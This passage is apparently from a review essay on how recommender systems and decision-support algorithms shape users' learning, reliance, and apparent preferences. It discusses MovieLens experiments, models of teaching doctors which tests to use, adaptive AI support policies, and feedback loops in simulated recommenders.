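Another reason the simulation may overstate the loss is that it assumes users learn only from what they consume. A field experiment on the live MovieLens site shows that this is not quite true. For each of more than 1,000 users, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest into three groups. They let the site recommend films from the first group. They asked users what they expected of films in the second group, which drew attention to those films without recommending them. The third group was a control.

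Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of those they had only considered, and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. When users were very uncertain about a film, a recommendation made them less uncertain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, reports that recommendations affected what users watched by changing their beliefs, particularly among less experienced users.

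But what users learned from a recommendation seems to have been limited to the recommended film. Watching a film changed what they expected of similar films, while Aridor and colleagues found no such spillover from recommendations alone. A listener may learn from a recommendation that she would like a particular record, but she doesn't seem to learn much about jazz from it. Rafieian and Zuo's assumption may be close to right for the kind of learning that would help her choose on her own.

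### When following is cheap

If the system is always available and always acts in her interest, a user can ignore her counterfactual regret, because she never has to choose alone. People give up many skills under these conditions. The regret matters if the service closes, raises its price or changes its aims, or if she has to rely on her own taste where the service isn't available, such as in a record shop or at a friend's party. She may also not foresee the problem. In an experiment by researchers at Vanderbilt and Ohio State universities, people who learned from personalised samples became very confident in wrong judgements, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*.

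When people rely on recommendations and learn less, this may harm others too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society in which a person's effort to learn about her own situation also adds a little to everyone's general knowledge. People ignore this benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make. If AI advice about their own situations is accurate enough, and they readily cut back their effort in response, general knowledge can eventually disappear. In this model, the best level of accuracy for society is therefore below the maximum.

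The analogy with recommenders is only partial, because someone who follows recommendations still produces data whenever she plays a record. But that data increasingly consists of reactions to what the system already recommends, and the listener who would have tried an unpromising record and discovered that it was good no longer does so.

### Reliance as habit

None of this fits a user who keeps scrolling while thinking that she ought to stop. Her problem isn't a lack of information, and the feed isn't giving her the best available evening. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model this kind of reliance with a user who has two decision systems. A habitual system keeps a running value for each action based on the rewards that followed it. A goal-directed system plans ahead using a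 model of what leads to what. The user acts on a mixture:

value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose planning assigns the feed a value of −1, because she would lose sleep, and a book a value of 1. Her habitual system assigns values based on past rewards, 3 for the feed and 0 for the book. The mixed values are 3 − 4β for the feed and β for the book, so she opens the feed whenever β is below 0.6, even though she has correctly judged through planning that the book is better.

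Livella and colleagues placed such users in a small simulated world where a short session on social media could drift into a long one with bad after-effects. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive mainly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. The researchers label these users "addicted", though they do not mean a clinical diagnosis. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform.

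They then paired the engagement module with a second module that was rewarded when the user stayed away from content and penalized when she stayed too long. This produced more balanced use, but over time many users stopped using the platform entirely. Letting both modules learn from every interaction made balanced use more stable and greatly reduced the addictive pattern. The results come entirely from synthetic users in a simplified world.

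The two explanations predict different behaviour if recommendations suddenly became worse and the user knew it. Someone who followed them for the information would stop, while someone who followed them out of habit would carry on for some time. The remedies also differ. Random days without recommendations give an uninformed user a chance to learn her tastes, but a habitual user may already know them. The explanations can overlap, however. In Livella and colleagues' model, addictive behaviour arises partly from the difficulty of exploring a complicated environment, so some users may stay with the feed because they never discovered anything better.

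A recommendation can also change what a person wants to do without giving her information or creating a habit. In an example from *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022), a decision-maker who receives a "safe" recommendation becomes reluctant to take the risky action, as if going against the advice carried a penalty. She then follows the advice more often, and her choices reflect less of what she knows. The designer does best to issue that recommendation less often.

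### Learning when to trust the adviser

The argument for following also assumes that the user knows the system chooses better than she does. The follower in Rafieian and Zuo's model accepts this by definition, but a real user has to find it out, which is a different task from learning about the options. She could know her own tastes well but be unsure whether the service knows them better, or trust the service for good reason while knowing little about jazz.

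Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how hard this second task is. In each round, a person makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. She has her own level of confidence that "yes" is right, and an AI system reports its confidence as well. She has to learn what to do for each combination of the two. With |H| levels of human confidence and |B| levels of AI confidence, they prove that in the worst case any learner's regret over T rounds grows at least in the order of

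√(|H| × |B| × T)

With four levels of her own and thirteen of the AI's, there are 52 combinations to learn about separately.

The problem becomes easier if the two confidences are *aligned*, meaning that the chance that "yes" is right never falls when either one rises. For each level of her own confidence, she then needs to learn only the threshold the AI's confidence must reach before she says yes. She has four thresholds to learn instead of 52 combinations, and her regret is at most on the order of √(|H| × T × log T), however finely the AI reports its confidence.

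Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on records from two studies. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 people made 15,063 predictions across four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm. In all the card-game groups and three of the four tasks, programs that looked for thresholds learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was predicting people's incomes from census data, where higher AI confidence did not reliably mean a higher chance of "yes". The learners were programs working through shuffled records, so the results show how hard the problem is, but not how people come to trust an adviser.

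Their result also depends on full feedback. After each decision, the person learns the right answer and so knows how either choice would have turned out. Someone using a recommender doesn't get this. If she accepts the record the service suggests, she never hears the one she would have chosen. With such limited evidence, even a careful decision-maker can fail to learn whether she or the machine decides better. De Véricourt and Gurkan's *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* analyses someone who supervises a machine on high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether to perform a biopsy, and who concentrates on getting the current case right. She may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever dismissing it, or she may come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better.

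A user who follows every recommendation learns how much she enjoys what the service picks but has nothing to compare it with. Occasional days without recommendations would give her a comparison, but an unfair one, because she has learned little while following the service. If her own picks disappoint her on those days, she may reasonably conclude that she needs the service, without knowing how much better she would choose if she had relied on it less.

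## Helping now or teaching for later

A service could give its users more practice at choosing for themselves, but they would enjoy some of their choices less. An adviser faces a similar tradeoff when the user is learning how to judge something. For example, a doctor may have to assess a patient's risk of a bacterial infection. The right answer doesn't depend on her tastes, but she doesn't know how much weight to give each test result. An algorithm trained on far more patients can weigh the results more accurately. It can choose tests she already knows how to read, or better ones that she will make mistakes with while she learns.

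*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this choice. For each patient, an algorithm selects a limited number of tests, and a doctor sees the results and predicts the patient's risk herself. The true risk is a constant plus a weighted sum of the test results. The doctor starts with her own weight for each test, which moves closer to the true weight each time she uses that test. She learns nothing about tests that the algorithm doesn't select.

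Test results in the model are independent of one another and scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If she hasn't run a test, she assumes an average result. Writing aᵢ for the true weight of test i and hᵢ for hers, her expected squared error is

error = Σ aᵢ² (tests not shown) + Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² (tests shown)

plus a constant if she is wrong about the average risk, which no choice of tests can change. Leaving a test out loses the information in it, and showing it adds whatever error she makes in reading it. Showing a test with a positive weight therefore helps her on the current patient only if her own weight is above zero and less than twice the true one. Beyond that point she overreacts so badly that she would do better without it.

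Designers already make such choices. Noti and colleagues point out that many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

### Three tests and a fast learner

In their medical example, the doctor understands test 2 perfectly, slightly overrates test 3, and greatly overrates test 1, which is the most informative.

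| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error added if left out | Error added if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm does best to show tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.09 + 0 + 0.0025, or 0.0925. Showing all three gives 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 from showing her nothing. An algorithm that ignored how she reads the results would still recommend all three, because it would make good use of them itself.

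Now suppose that patients keep coming and that she needs to use a test only once to learn its true weight. If the algorithm always shows tests 2 and 3, her error is 0.0925 on the first patient and 0.09 on every later one. She has corrected her small mistake about test 3 but has never seen test 1. If the algorithm always shows all three, her error is 0.2525 on the first patient and zero after that. Over T patients, the totals are

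all three tests: 0.2525

tests 2 and 3 only: 0.0925 + 0.09 × (T − 1)

After two patients the second total is 0.1825, so teaching is still behind. After three it is 0.2725, and teaching is ahead for good.

A designer may care less about distant patients than about the current one. The model represents this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the error by δ for each patient further into the future. The total for tests 2 and 3 becomes 0.0925 + 0.09 × δ/(1 − δ), while the total for all three stays at 0.2525. Teaching is better when

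0.16 < 0.09 × δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > 0.16/0.25, or 0.64. The discount factor can also stand for the probability that there will be another patient. With δ at 0.64, the doctor can expect to see about 2.8 patients in all, which fits the earlier finding that teaching pulls ahead at the third.

Few people learn a test from one use. Noti and colleagues also consider a doctor whose error about a test shrinks by a constant factor each time she uses it. If a fraction w of the error remains after each use, the same comparison gives a threshold of

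δ = 0.16 / (0.25 − 0.09w²)

| Share of her error left after each use | Discount factor needed for teaching to win | Expected number of patients at that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19.2 |

Even a doctor who corrects only a tenth of her error each time is worth teaching if she is likely to see more than about ten patients. Over a career of thousands of patients, teaching her is almost always worthwhile.

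But teaching the doctor leaves the first patients worse off. In the example, the first patient gets a less accurate prediction than one made with no tests at all, and the benefits go to other people. Noti and colleagues accept that when a patient needs urgent help, it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows. They also ask whether an algorithm that withholds the more informative test is simplifying the problem for the doctor or manipulating her. Their model doesn't distinguish between the two, since the algorithm does the same thing in both cases. They are more troubled when the tests that suit her understanding are costly or invasive as well as less informative.

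### Why the selection never needs to change

Noti and colleagues prove that in this model, however gradually the doctor learns, some optimal plan shows the same set of tests to every patient from the beginning. Starting with easy tests and introducing the hard one later, as a human teacher might, therefore never beats the best fixed selection.

The fast learner shows why. Suppose the algorithm shows her only tests 2 and 3 for a while and then adds test 1. The discounted total for this plan always lies between the total for adding test 1 immediately and the total for never adding it, so waiting can't be better than both. The calculation will be the same for the next patient, so if the lesson is ever worth the short-term loss, it is worth it now.

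The general proof uses a similar argument about switching. Suppose it is worth showing the doctor one set of tests for one more patient before switching to another set. After that patient, she will be better at using the first set and no better at using the tests found only in the second. Delaying the switch again must then be at least as worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies after every later patient. So any plan that includes a switch can be matched by one that never switches.

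This makes the best selection easy to find. The algorithm calculates the long-run value of each test separately:

value of test i = aᵢ² / (1 − δ) − (aᵢ − hᵢ)² × Σ δᵗ φ(t)

Here hᵢ is her weight at the start, φ(t) is the share of her squared error that remains after she has used the test t times, and the sum runs over all future patients. The algorithm picks the tests with the highest values, up to its limit, and leaves out any with a negative value.

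The limit matters because learning one test can mean going without another. Suppose the fast learner can order only one test per patient. Test 1 gives an error of 0.30 on the first patient and 0.05 on each later one, while test 2 gives 0.10 every time. The total errors are equal after five patients, and the algorithm chooses to teach only if the discount factor exceeds 0.8.

Noti and colleagues also prove that the selected tests never become less informative as the discount factor rises, and that above some value below 1, the algorithm picks the most informative set its limit allows. They further show that a faster learner gets tests at least as informative as those a slower learner gets. This could widen existing differences between doctors, because an algorithm that rates a doctor as a slow learner may give her tests she can learn less from.

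The algorithm needs the true weights, the doctor's beliefs and her speed of learning, which is a demanding requirement. But its errors do limited damage, since it only chooses what she sees. For a single patient in the example, it would wrongly include test 1 only if it estimated the weight at above 0.4, when the true weight is 0.3. A smaller error would make it drop test 3, if it estimated the weight at below 0.075 instead of 0.1, but losing that test would leave her only 0.0075 worse off. In general, it takes a large error to confuse two tests of very different value, and confusing tests of similar value does little harm.

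A more basic assumption is that using a test teaches the doctor its true weight. The model leaves out what feedback she receives and how she learns from it. She may never find out whether a patient she sent home had an infection. Unlike a listener, though, she can't be put off test 1 by a bad early experience, because in the model she always orders the tests that the algorithm recommends.

The algorithm's objective also counts her learning only through the predictions she makes with its help. If δ is the chance that the arrangement continues, the objective ignores everything that happens after it ends. An algorithm with δ at 0.6 would leave her believing that test 1 deserves a weight of 0.8. If it then disappeared and she ordered all three tests herself, her error on the first patient would be 0.25, whereas an early lesson would have reduced it to zero. A slower learner would need more patients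 to correct the mistake. Counterfactual regret measures the same kind of hidden loss for someone who follows recommendations. A hospital that wants its doctors to judge well on their own should count the patients they will see without the algorithm, which makes teaching worthwhile sooner.

### When test results go together

In Noti and colleagues' model, the doctor's opinion of a test doesn't matter unless she runs it. This assumes that test results are independent, but in practice they are often correlated. For example, a patient with a worrying chest X-ray is more likely to have low oxygen levels. Guan, Raman and Fang (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features*, study a doctor who uses the results she has to estimate the ones she lacks. She then applies her own weights to the estimates, so a wrong belief about a test she has never run can make her predictions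 less accurate.

In their simplest case, two tests have the same true weight, and she can order only one per patient. Suppose that weight is 1, the correlation between the results is 0.5, she starts out giving both tests a weight of 0, and using a test once teaches her the right weight for it. Some uncertainty remains about the result of the test she doesn't order. It is the same whichever test that is, and the errors below exclude it.

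| Patient | Same test every time | Other test for the second patient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 |
| Each later patient | 0.25 | 0 |

If she sticks to the first test, she reads it correctly but keeps ignoring what it implies about the second, which adds 0.5², or 0.25, to her loss per patient. Switching adds an extra 0.75 once and reduces her loss by 0.25 on each later patient, so the two plans have the same total loss after three more patients. If the test results were independent, switching would add more loss at first and reduce none later.

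For a doctor whose error about a test is divided by α with each use, Guan and colleagues calculate exactly how much correlation it takes before a fixed selection stops being the best plan:

ρ* = √( (1 − δ) / (1 − δ/α²) )

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a doctor who halves her error each time, variety becomes worthwhile once the correlation between the tests reaches about 0.12. So a weak correlation is enough when the algorithm gives future outcomes nearly as much weight as present ones.

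A fixed selection can also be much worse than the best plan. Guan and colleagues prove that whenever any of the results are correlated, there are ways of learning for which the best fixed selection loses at least

constant × δ / (1 − δ)

times as much as the best plan overall. The constant depends on the correlations and on how many tests the algorithm may select. The other factor is 99 when δ is 0.99 and 999 when it is 0.999, so there is no limit to how badly a fixed selection can do. The proof uses a deliberately awkward case, in which the doctor is badly wrong about one test and would correct her belief permanently after using it once. A fixed selection must either leave her wrong forever or keep showing her that test when she would be better off with others.

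The best plan starts by varying the tests and eventually settles on one set, unless several sets are equally good in the end. Chan and colleagues' robots arrived at a similar routine, trying every option evenly before letting the user choose, but for a different reason. The robots relied on the user's learning to find out what she liked. Guan and colleagues' algorithm has all the information from the start and varies the tests only to correct the user's beliefs. Their theorem doesn't establish how long the varied phase must last, and that phase may be short.

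Correlated results also make the best plan much harder to find. The algorithm only has to rank the tests when results are independent, but with correlation the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Guan and colleagues give a method that finds the exact answer for a fixed number of patients by tracking how often the doctor has used each test. For ten tests and fifty patients, that could require a table with around 10¹⁷ entries, so they suggest planning only the early rounds and then repeating the last selection.

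In simulations of doctors with randomly drawn weights, stronger correlation led to a longer varied phase. Fixed selections did worse when correlation was stronger, learning was faster or the discount factor was higher. When the algorithm's information about the doctor and the tests was wrong by up to 50%, performance fell by less than 20%.

How much a real doctor would lose from a fixed selection depends on how she learns. The model assumes that she discovers the true weight of the test she uses and learns nothing about the other. If she instead learned by watching how test 1 and the illness went together, in the numerical example she would come to give test 1 a weight of 1.5, because a high result on test 1 also signals a high result on test 2. Her predictions would then be as good as test 1 alone allows, and the fixed selection would do no harm while it lasted. Her mistake would show up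 only when she saw both results and counted the same evidence twice. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that she might learn something from the results she estimates, and leave this for later work.

On either account of how she learns, a narrow selection leaves her with a false belief about at least one test. She is like the consumer Della Lena and colleagues describe, who can't tell which part of a bundle she enjoys. Varying the tests helps her in the same way that varying the bundles would help the consumer.

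### Choosing the kind of help

A real system can also choose whether to give an answer, offer a hint, or leave the person to work it out. Researchers have to find out which of these teaches anything. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a program to make this choice for each person and each question.

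They had to pick the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is 31, works as a cook, is obese, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. One set contains pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other contains running, dancing and rope skipping. An expert in human movement had decided the right answers. Each answer depended on one of four concepts: exercise intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition, or safety.

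The program could offer four kinds of support:

- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation, such as a remark that pilates supports flexibility
- a recommendation together with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the assisted questions in the first study and on 28.6% in the later experiments. When it was wrong, its explanation was true but unhelpful.

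Buçinca and colleagues first collected data from 142 people recruited online. Each person answered 33 questions, 24 with a randomly assigned kind of support and nine as tests without AI. The tests came before, between and after two blocks of assisted questions. Within a block, all the questions about a concept came with the same kind of support, so the researchers could compare the kinds by how well people later answered questions about that concept without AI.

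They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. For each question the reward was

reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × learning

where accuracy is 1 if the person's answer to the current question was right, and learning is 1 if she later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help. To get a policy that aimed at accuracy, the researchers set λ to 0 and ignored future rewards. For the learning policy, they set λ to 1 and gave future rewards nearly full weight. The two settings resemble an impatient and a patient version of Noti and colleagues' algorithm, except that here nobody had to write down how people learn.

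The policies distinguished 64 situations based on the concept, whether the AI was right, how the person had done so far on that concept, her score on the opening test, and her *need for cognition*, a psychological measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. People who scored high on need for cognition were more than twice as likely as the others to press the button for advice.

### Accuracy improved more reliably than learning

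The researchers tested the policies in two experiments with 316 and 964 new participants, whom they randomly assigned to a policy or another form of support. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other support, including those who always got a recommendation with an explanation, those who always got an explanation alone, and those who got random kinds of help. With the accuracy policy, people and the AI together could outperform either one alone.

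The results for learning were weaker. The learning policy led to significantly more learning than the accuracy policy only among people low in need for cognition, and only in the first experiment. One positive result across two groups and two experiments is weak evidence, especially since it didn't recur in the larger experiment.

Buçinca and colleagues think the method is sound but that too few of the program's four options were good for learning. They know of only one kind of support that had been shown to help people learn, an explanation without a recommendation, and only one earlier study had shown it.

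The measure of learning may also have been too coarse. In the data-collection study, each test had three questions, one per concept, with two possible answers each. Someone who guessed would get all three right one time in eight. Accuracy was easier to work with because the program received a result after every question. A designer who wants a system to teach will often have this problem, because the benefits of teaching, unlike the immediate benefits of help, appear only when someone gives a test.

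The accuracy result is also conditional, because the description of each situation given to the policy included whether the AI's advice was right. Buçinca and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other factors from confusing the results. With this information, a policy can withhold a recommendation when it is wrong. A deployed system would have only an estimate of its own reliability, so it would probably improve accuracy less.

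A press release from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the gain in accuracy but leaves out the mixed results for learning. Someone who read only the release could think adaptive support had solved the problem of lost skills. The release also names Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos as co-authors, while the paper lists Buçinca, Siddharth Swaroop, Amanda Paluch, Susan Murphy and Gajos.

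### Testing people without the AI

This study is useful for judging dependence because it includes questions that people answer without AI. People can look competent while the system is helping them, and only a test without it shows what they have learned. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who received recommendations with explanations did not seem to learn from them, while people who received explanations alone did. They also cite work that found recommendations with explanations can make people wrongly confident that they could do similar tasks in future.

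However, help doesn't always prevent learning. Noti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Noti and Chen in which people learned by using an algorithm repeatedly, and it was better for the algorithm not to give a recommendation every time. This fits Rafieian and Zuo's simulations, in which removing the recommender some of the time preserved most of what users would have learned alone.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effects of long-term use. Judging by the pay, a session in the data-collection study lasted about eleven minutes. That may be long enough to learn that pilates helps with flexibility, but a skill built up over years could fade in ways that such a short session can't reveal. The participants were also beginners at the task, so even a finding that relying on the AI kept them from acquiring a skill wouldn't settle whether an experienced doctor who relies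 on it would lose a skill she already has.

The learning result compares two AI policies, so it can't show whether either group learned less than it would have with no AI. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to practise alone, then test everyone without help. A study that compares the same doctors before and after their clinic adopts an AI system can cover a much longer period, but if the doctors do worse on their own afterwards, the cause could be the AI or a change in patients, workload or staff.

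Researchers have tested people after withdrawing AI help in school mathematics and in colonoscopy. Those skills take far longer to build than anything learned in eleven minutes of choosing exercises, so nobody could predict the results from such a short task.

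## How much of an apparent preference comes from the system

A hospital can check a doctor's judgement by having her assess patients without the algorithm, because each patient either has an infection or doesn't. A music service can't check its picture of a listener's taste in this way. It has only her *apparent preference*, meaning what she seems to want judging by her recorded choices, and it helped to produce those choices. The problem can be set out as an argument with three premises:

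1. What a user chooses depends on what she has experienced and on which options and information she sees.
2. The system has influenced both.
3. The system treats her choices as evidence of what she prefers.

It follows that the record of her choices partly measures the system's own past influence.

The experiments with placed rewards and uneven exposure support the first premise. The second is a matter of degree, since someone who opens the service only to play an album she has already picked gives the service little influence. The third depends on how the service analyzes its data. If it offers a listener pop 80 times and jazz 20 times, and she accepts half the offers of each, she plays pop 40 times and jazz 10 times. Dividing plays by offers gives the same rate for both, which corrects for the service's influence on what she saw but not on what she learned. If she turns down jazz because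 the service's first jazz pick was dull, her acceptance rate for jazz really is low, and dividing by offers won't correct for that.

### What "partly" requires

The system's contribution to an apparent preference is the difference between what the user chooses with the system and what they would have chosen without it. "Without it" can mean at least two things. Suppose a listener plays pop on 24 evenings out of 30. If the service shut down for a month, she might still play pop on 22, because she has already formed her opinions. If she had never subscribed, she might have played it on 15. The service's current influence is then two evenings a month, while its accumulated influence is nine. An experiment that turns a system off measures something closer to the current influence.

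The comparison shows what caused a user's choices, but neither number shows whether the record of those choices reflects what she values. Left alone, the user in the A/B example abandons the better option two times out of three, so a system that kept her on it would strongly influence her choices and also bring them closer to what she values.

Nobody can observe the same person with and without the system over the same month. Researchers can instead randomly assign users to different systems, or randomize which items a system may recommend to each user. Either method estimates an average effect, which may differ greatly from the effect on any particular user.

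### Four reasons why a choice might change

A user who starts choosing differently after the system intervenes may have learned about a taste she already had. For example, a viewer who has seen one dull subtitled film avoids all others until a service recommends a Korean thriller. She enjoys it and begins to choose more subtitled films, which she would have enjoyed all along.

A user's taste may also have changed. For example, a woman who has heard a lot of opera dislikes it, but a service keeps playing it while she works. Two years later, she enjoys the recordings that used to irritate her. She had no mistaken belief to correct, so this is a preference shift.

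A recommendation can also sway a single decision and leave both beliefs and tastes as they were. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* gives the example of a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Let a be the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and b the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. Without a recommendation, the judge releases the defendant if she thinks the probability of a bad outcome is at most

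a / (a + b)

If an algorithm has recommended jail, she also fears the consequences of overruling it and being wrong. With d for this extra cost, the threshold becomes

a / (a + b + d)

With a = 1, b = 3 and d = 2, the risk above which the judge jails a defendant falls from 1/4 to 1/6. If she puts a defendant's risk at 20% after taking the algorithm's information into account, she jails him, although she would release someone with the same risk if there were no recommendation. Anyone who inferred her views from her decisions would overestimate how dangerous she thought he was. This result comes from a model and not an experiment, but McLaughlin and Spiess cite research on bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

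Finally, the user may be trying to train the algorithm. She might skip a song she loves because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do this. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions, and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them. They told different groups different things, but the player picked songs at random whatever the listener did, so differences between the groups had to come from what they had been told.

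Half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end. The others believed the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, Cen and colleagues told some people in each half that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no information about the algorithm.

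People who had heard about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who had heard about listening time (about 1.8 times as many, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 1.9). People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if giving up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

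Participants may have been trying to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues think this can't explain everything, because people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls not mentioned in the instructions. If people were using likes to get better recommendations, though, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did, so part of the response to that information may have been habit or a wish to cooperate.

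In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods. People who use the like button this way may be telling the service what they want more of, which isn't always what they enjoyed. Their likes can help the service if it interprets them correctly, but if it changes its algorithm, users may start to respond differently to the same songs.

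### Telling the explanations apart

Three tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could offer the user the same choice again without a recommendation. They could offer it in a session that she knows the system won't learn from. They could also have her return to something she knew well before the system intervened and ask how much she enjoys it now.

| Why the choice changed | Does the new choice last without the recommendation? | Does it last when the system won't learn from it? | Does she enjoy familiar items differently? |
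|---|---|---|---|
| She learned about a fixed taste | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her taste changed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The recommendation swayed that decision | No | Yes | No |
| She was training the algorithm | Yes | No | No |

Returning to familiar items separates learning from a change in taste. The viewer, who has only learned, should still find her first subtitled film dull, while the opera listener, whose taste has changed, should enjoy recordings she used to dislike. Removing the recommendation separates a decision it swayed from the other explanations. A session that the system won't learn from separates out strategy, because the user's choices there can't influence later recommendations.

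The tests are harder to run than they appear in the table. A person used to training her music service may keep doing it out of habit. Repetition can also make familiar records boring, so researchers would need a comparison group that heard them equally often without the system's intervention. More than one explanation may also apply to the same person.

It also helps to ask people what they expect before they choose. If their expectations change, they have probably learned something or changed their taste, because people can be swayed by a recommendation or try to train the algorithm without changing what they expect. Ordinary logs don't contain these expectations, but *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* does, including for films that people never went on to watch.

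### Feedback loops in simulation

When a system retrains on choices that it has influenced, the influence can build up. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave an early account of this feedback loop. Their simulated users had fixed tastes and already knew, on average, 98% of what each item was worth to them. In every round, a user picked the item with the highest score, where

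score = known value × rank^(−0.8)

and rank is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in first place beats the one in tenth place unless she values the tenth more than 6.3 times as much.

Chaney and colleagues simulated users whose tastes could not change, and compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained in every round. Repeated training made users' choices more alike without a corresponding increase in how much users benefited from them. Users whose choices had converged more also tended to benefit less than other users. Someone who read the log of choices as a record of preferences would wrongly conclude that these users' tastes had converged.

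The same loop can mislead engineers choosing between algorithms. They often test a new recommender by how well it predicts users' past choices. Chaney and colleagues point out that if an earlier recommender shaped those choices, the test favours algorithms that resemble that recommender.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent simulation to examine whether following recommendations narrows what each person consumes. The simulation drew on Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records to set up two years of choices. A user took one of 20 recommended items with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chose for herself, mostly from generally popular items and things she had consumed before. The researchers tested eight recommenders and retrained each one every simulated month.

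Barlacchi and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each user spread her consumption across items. It is 0 if she consumed all her items equally often and approaches 1 as she concentrates on a few. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more even listening under every recommender. On Amazon the differences were small and less consistent. But during each simulation, consumption became steadily less even, whatever the adoption rate. They conclude that the rise in individual diversity is illusory.

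Comparing different adoption rates at the same date isolates the effect of following recommendations. Change over time doesn't, because users' habits also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, where they never took a recommendation. That narrowing may come from the rule for unaided choices, which favours popular and familiar items. The measure may contribute too, because a user's Gini coefficient starts near zero if she has consumed everything once, and tends to rise as she returns to her favourites. A listener can end up with narrower habits than she started with but broader ones than if she had ignored the recommendations. A researcher who only compared her habits before and after would wrongly attribute all of the narrowing to the recommender.

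Listening can become more even without becoming wider, though. Someone who plays three artists ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, while someone who plays one artist 21 times and nine others once each has a coefficient of 0.6, despite hearing more artists. Barlacchi and colleagues found that users of one of the recommenders on Last.fm had mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already listened to.

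Their results for whole populations partly agree with those of Chaney and colleagues. On Amazon, purchases became more concentrated on popular items as adoption increased. Under the most extreme recommender, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Under three of the recommenders, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, both measures changed much less, so convergence seems to depend on the algorithm and the catalogue.

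### Random recommendations on a real site

In a simulation, researchers choose how strongly users respond to recommendations, but Aridor and colleagues measured that response in an experiment on MovieLens. They compared films the site could recommend with films that appeared only in surveys and with a control group of films. They matched the films in threes by predicted rating before assigning them at random, so each user had three sets of 250 films with similar predicted ratings.

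At the estimated viewing rates, a user would watch 7.5 of the recommendable films over six months, 3.5 of the films that appeared only in surveys, and 3 of the control films. About 60% of the viewing in the recommendable set therefore came from the site's intervention. A program that used viewing to measure preference would score users' preference for the recommendable films as two and a half times as strong as for the control films, even though the films were assigned to the groups at random.

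The 60% may overestimate how much recommendations add to viewing. If users watched a recommended film instead of a control film, the control films got fewer views than they would have on a site without recommendations. The 60% is also an average for films near the top of each user's list, so it is weak evidence about films that users find in other ways.

Users watched films that appeared only in surveys barely more often than the control films, so most of the effect didn't come from simply bringing a film to their attention. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. The surveys showed only a title and a poster, without a link to the details, so some of the difference probably reflects how easy it was to find out more. Since users' expectations also changed, learning is probably part of the explanation. But Aridor and colleagues did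 not test whether some people chose a film just because the site had called it a top pick.

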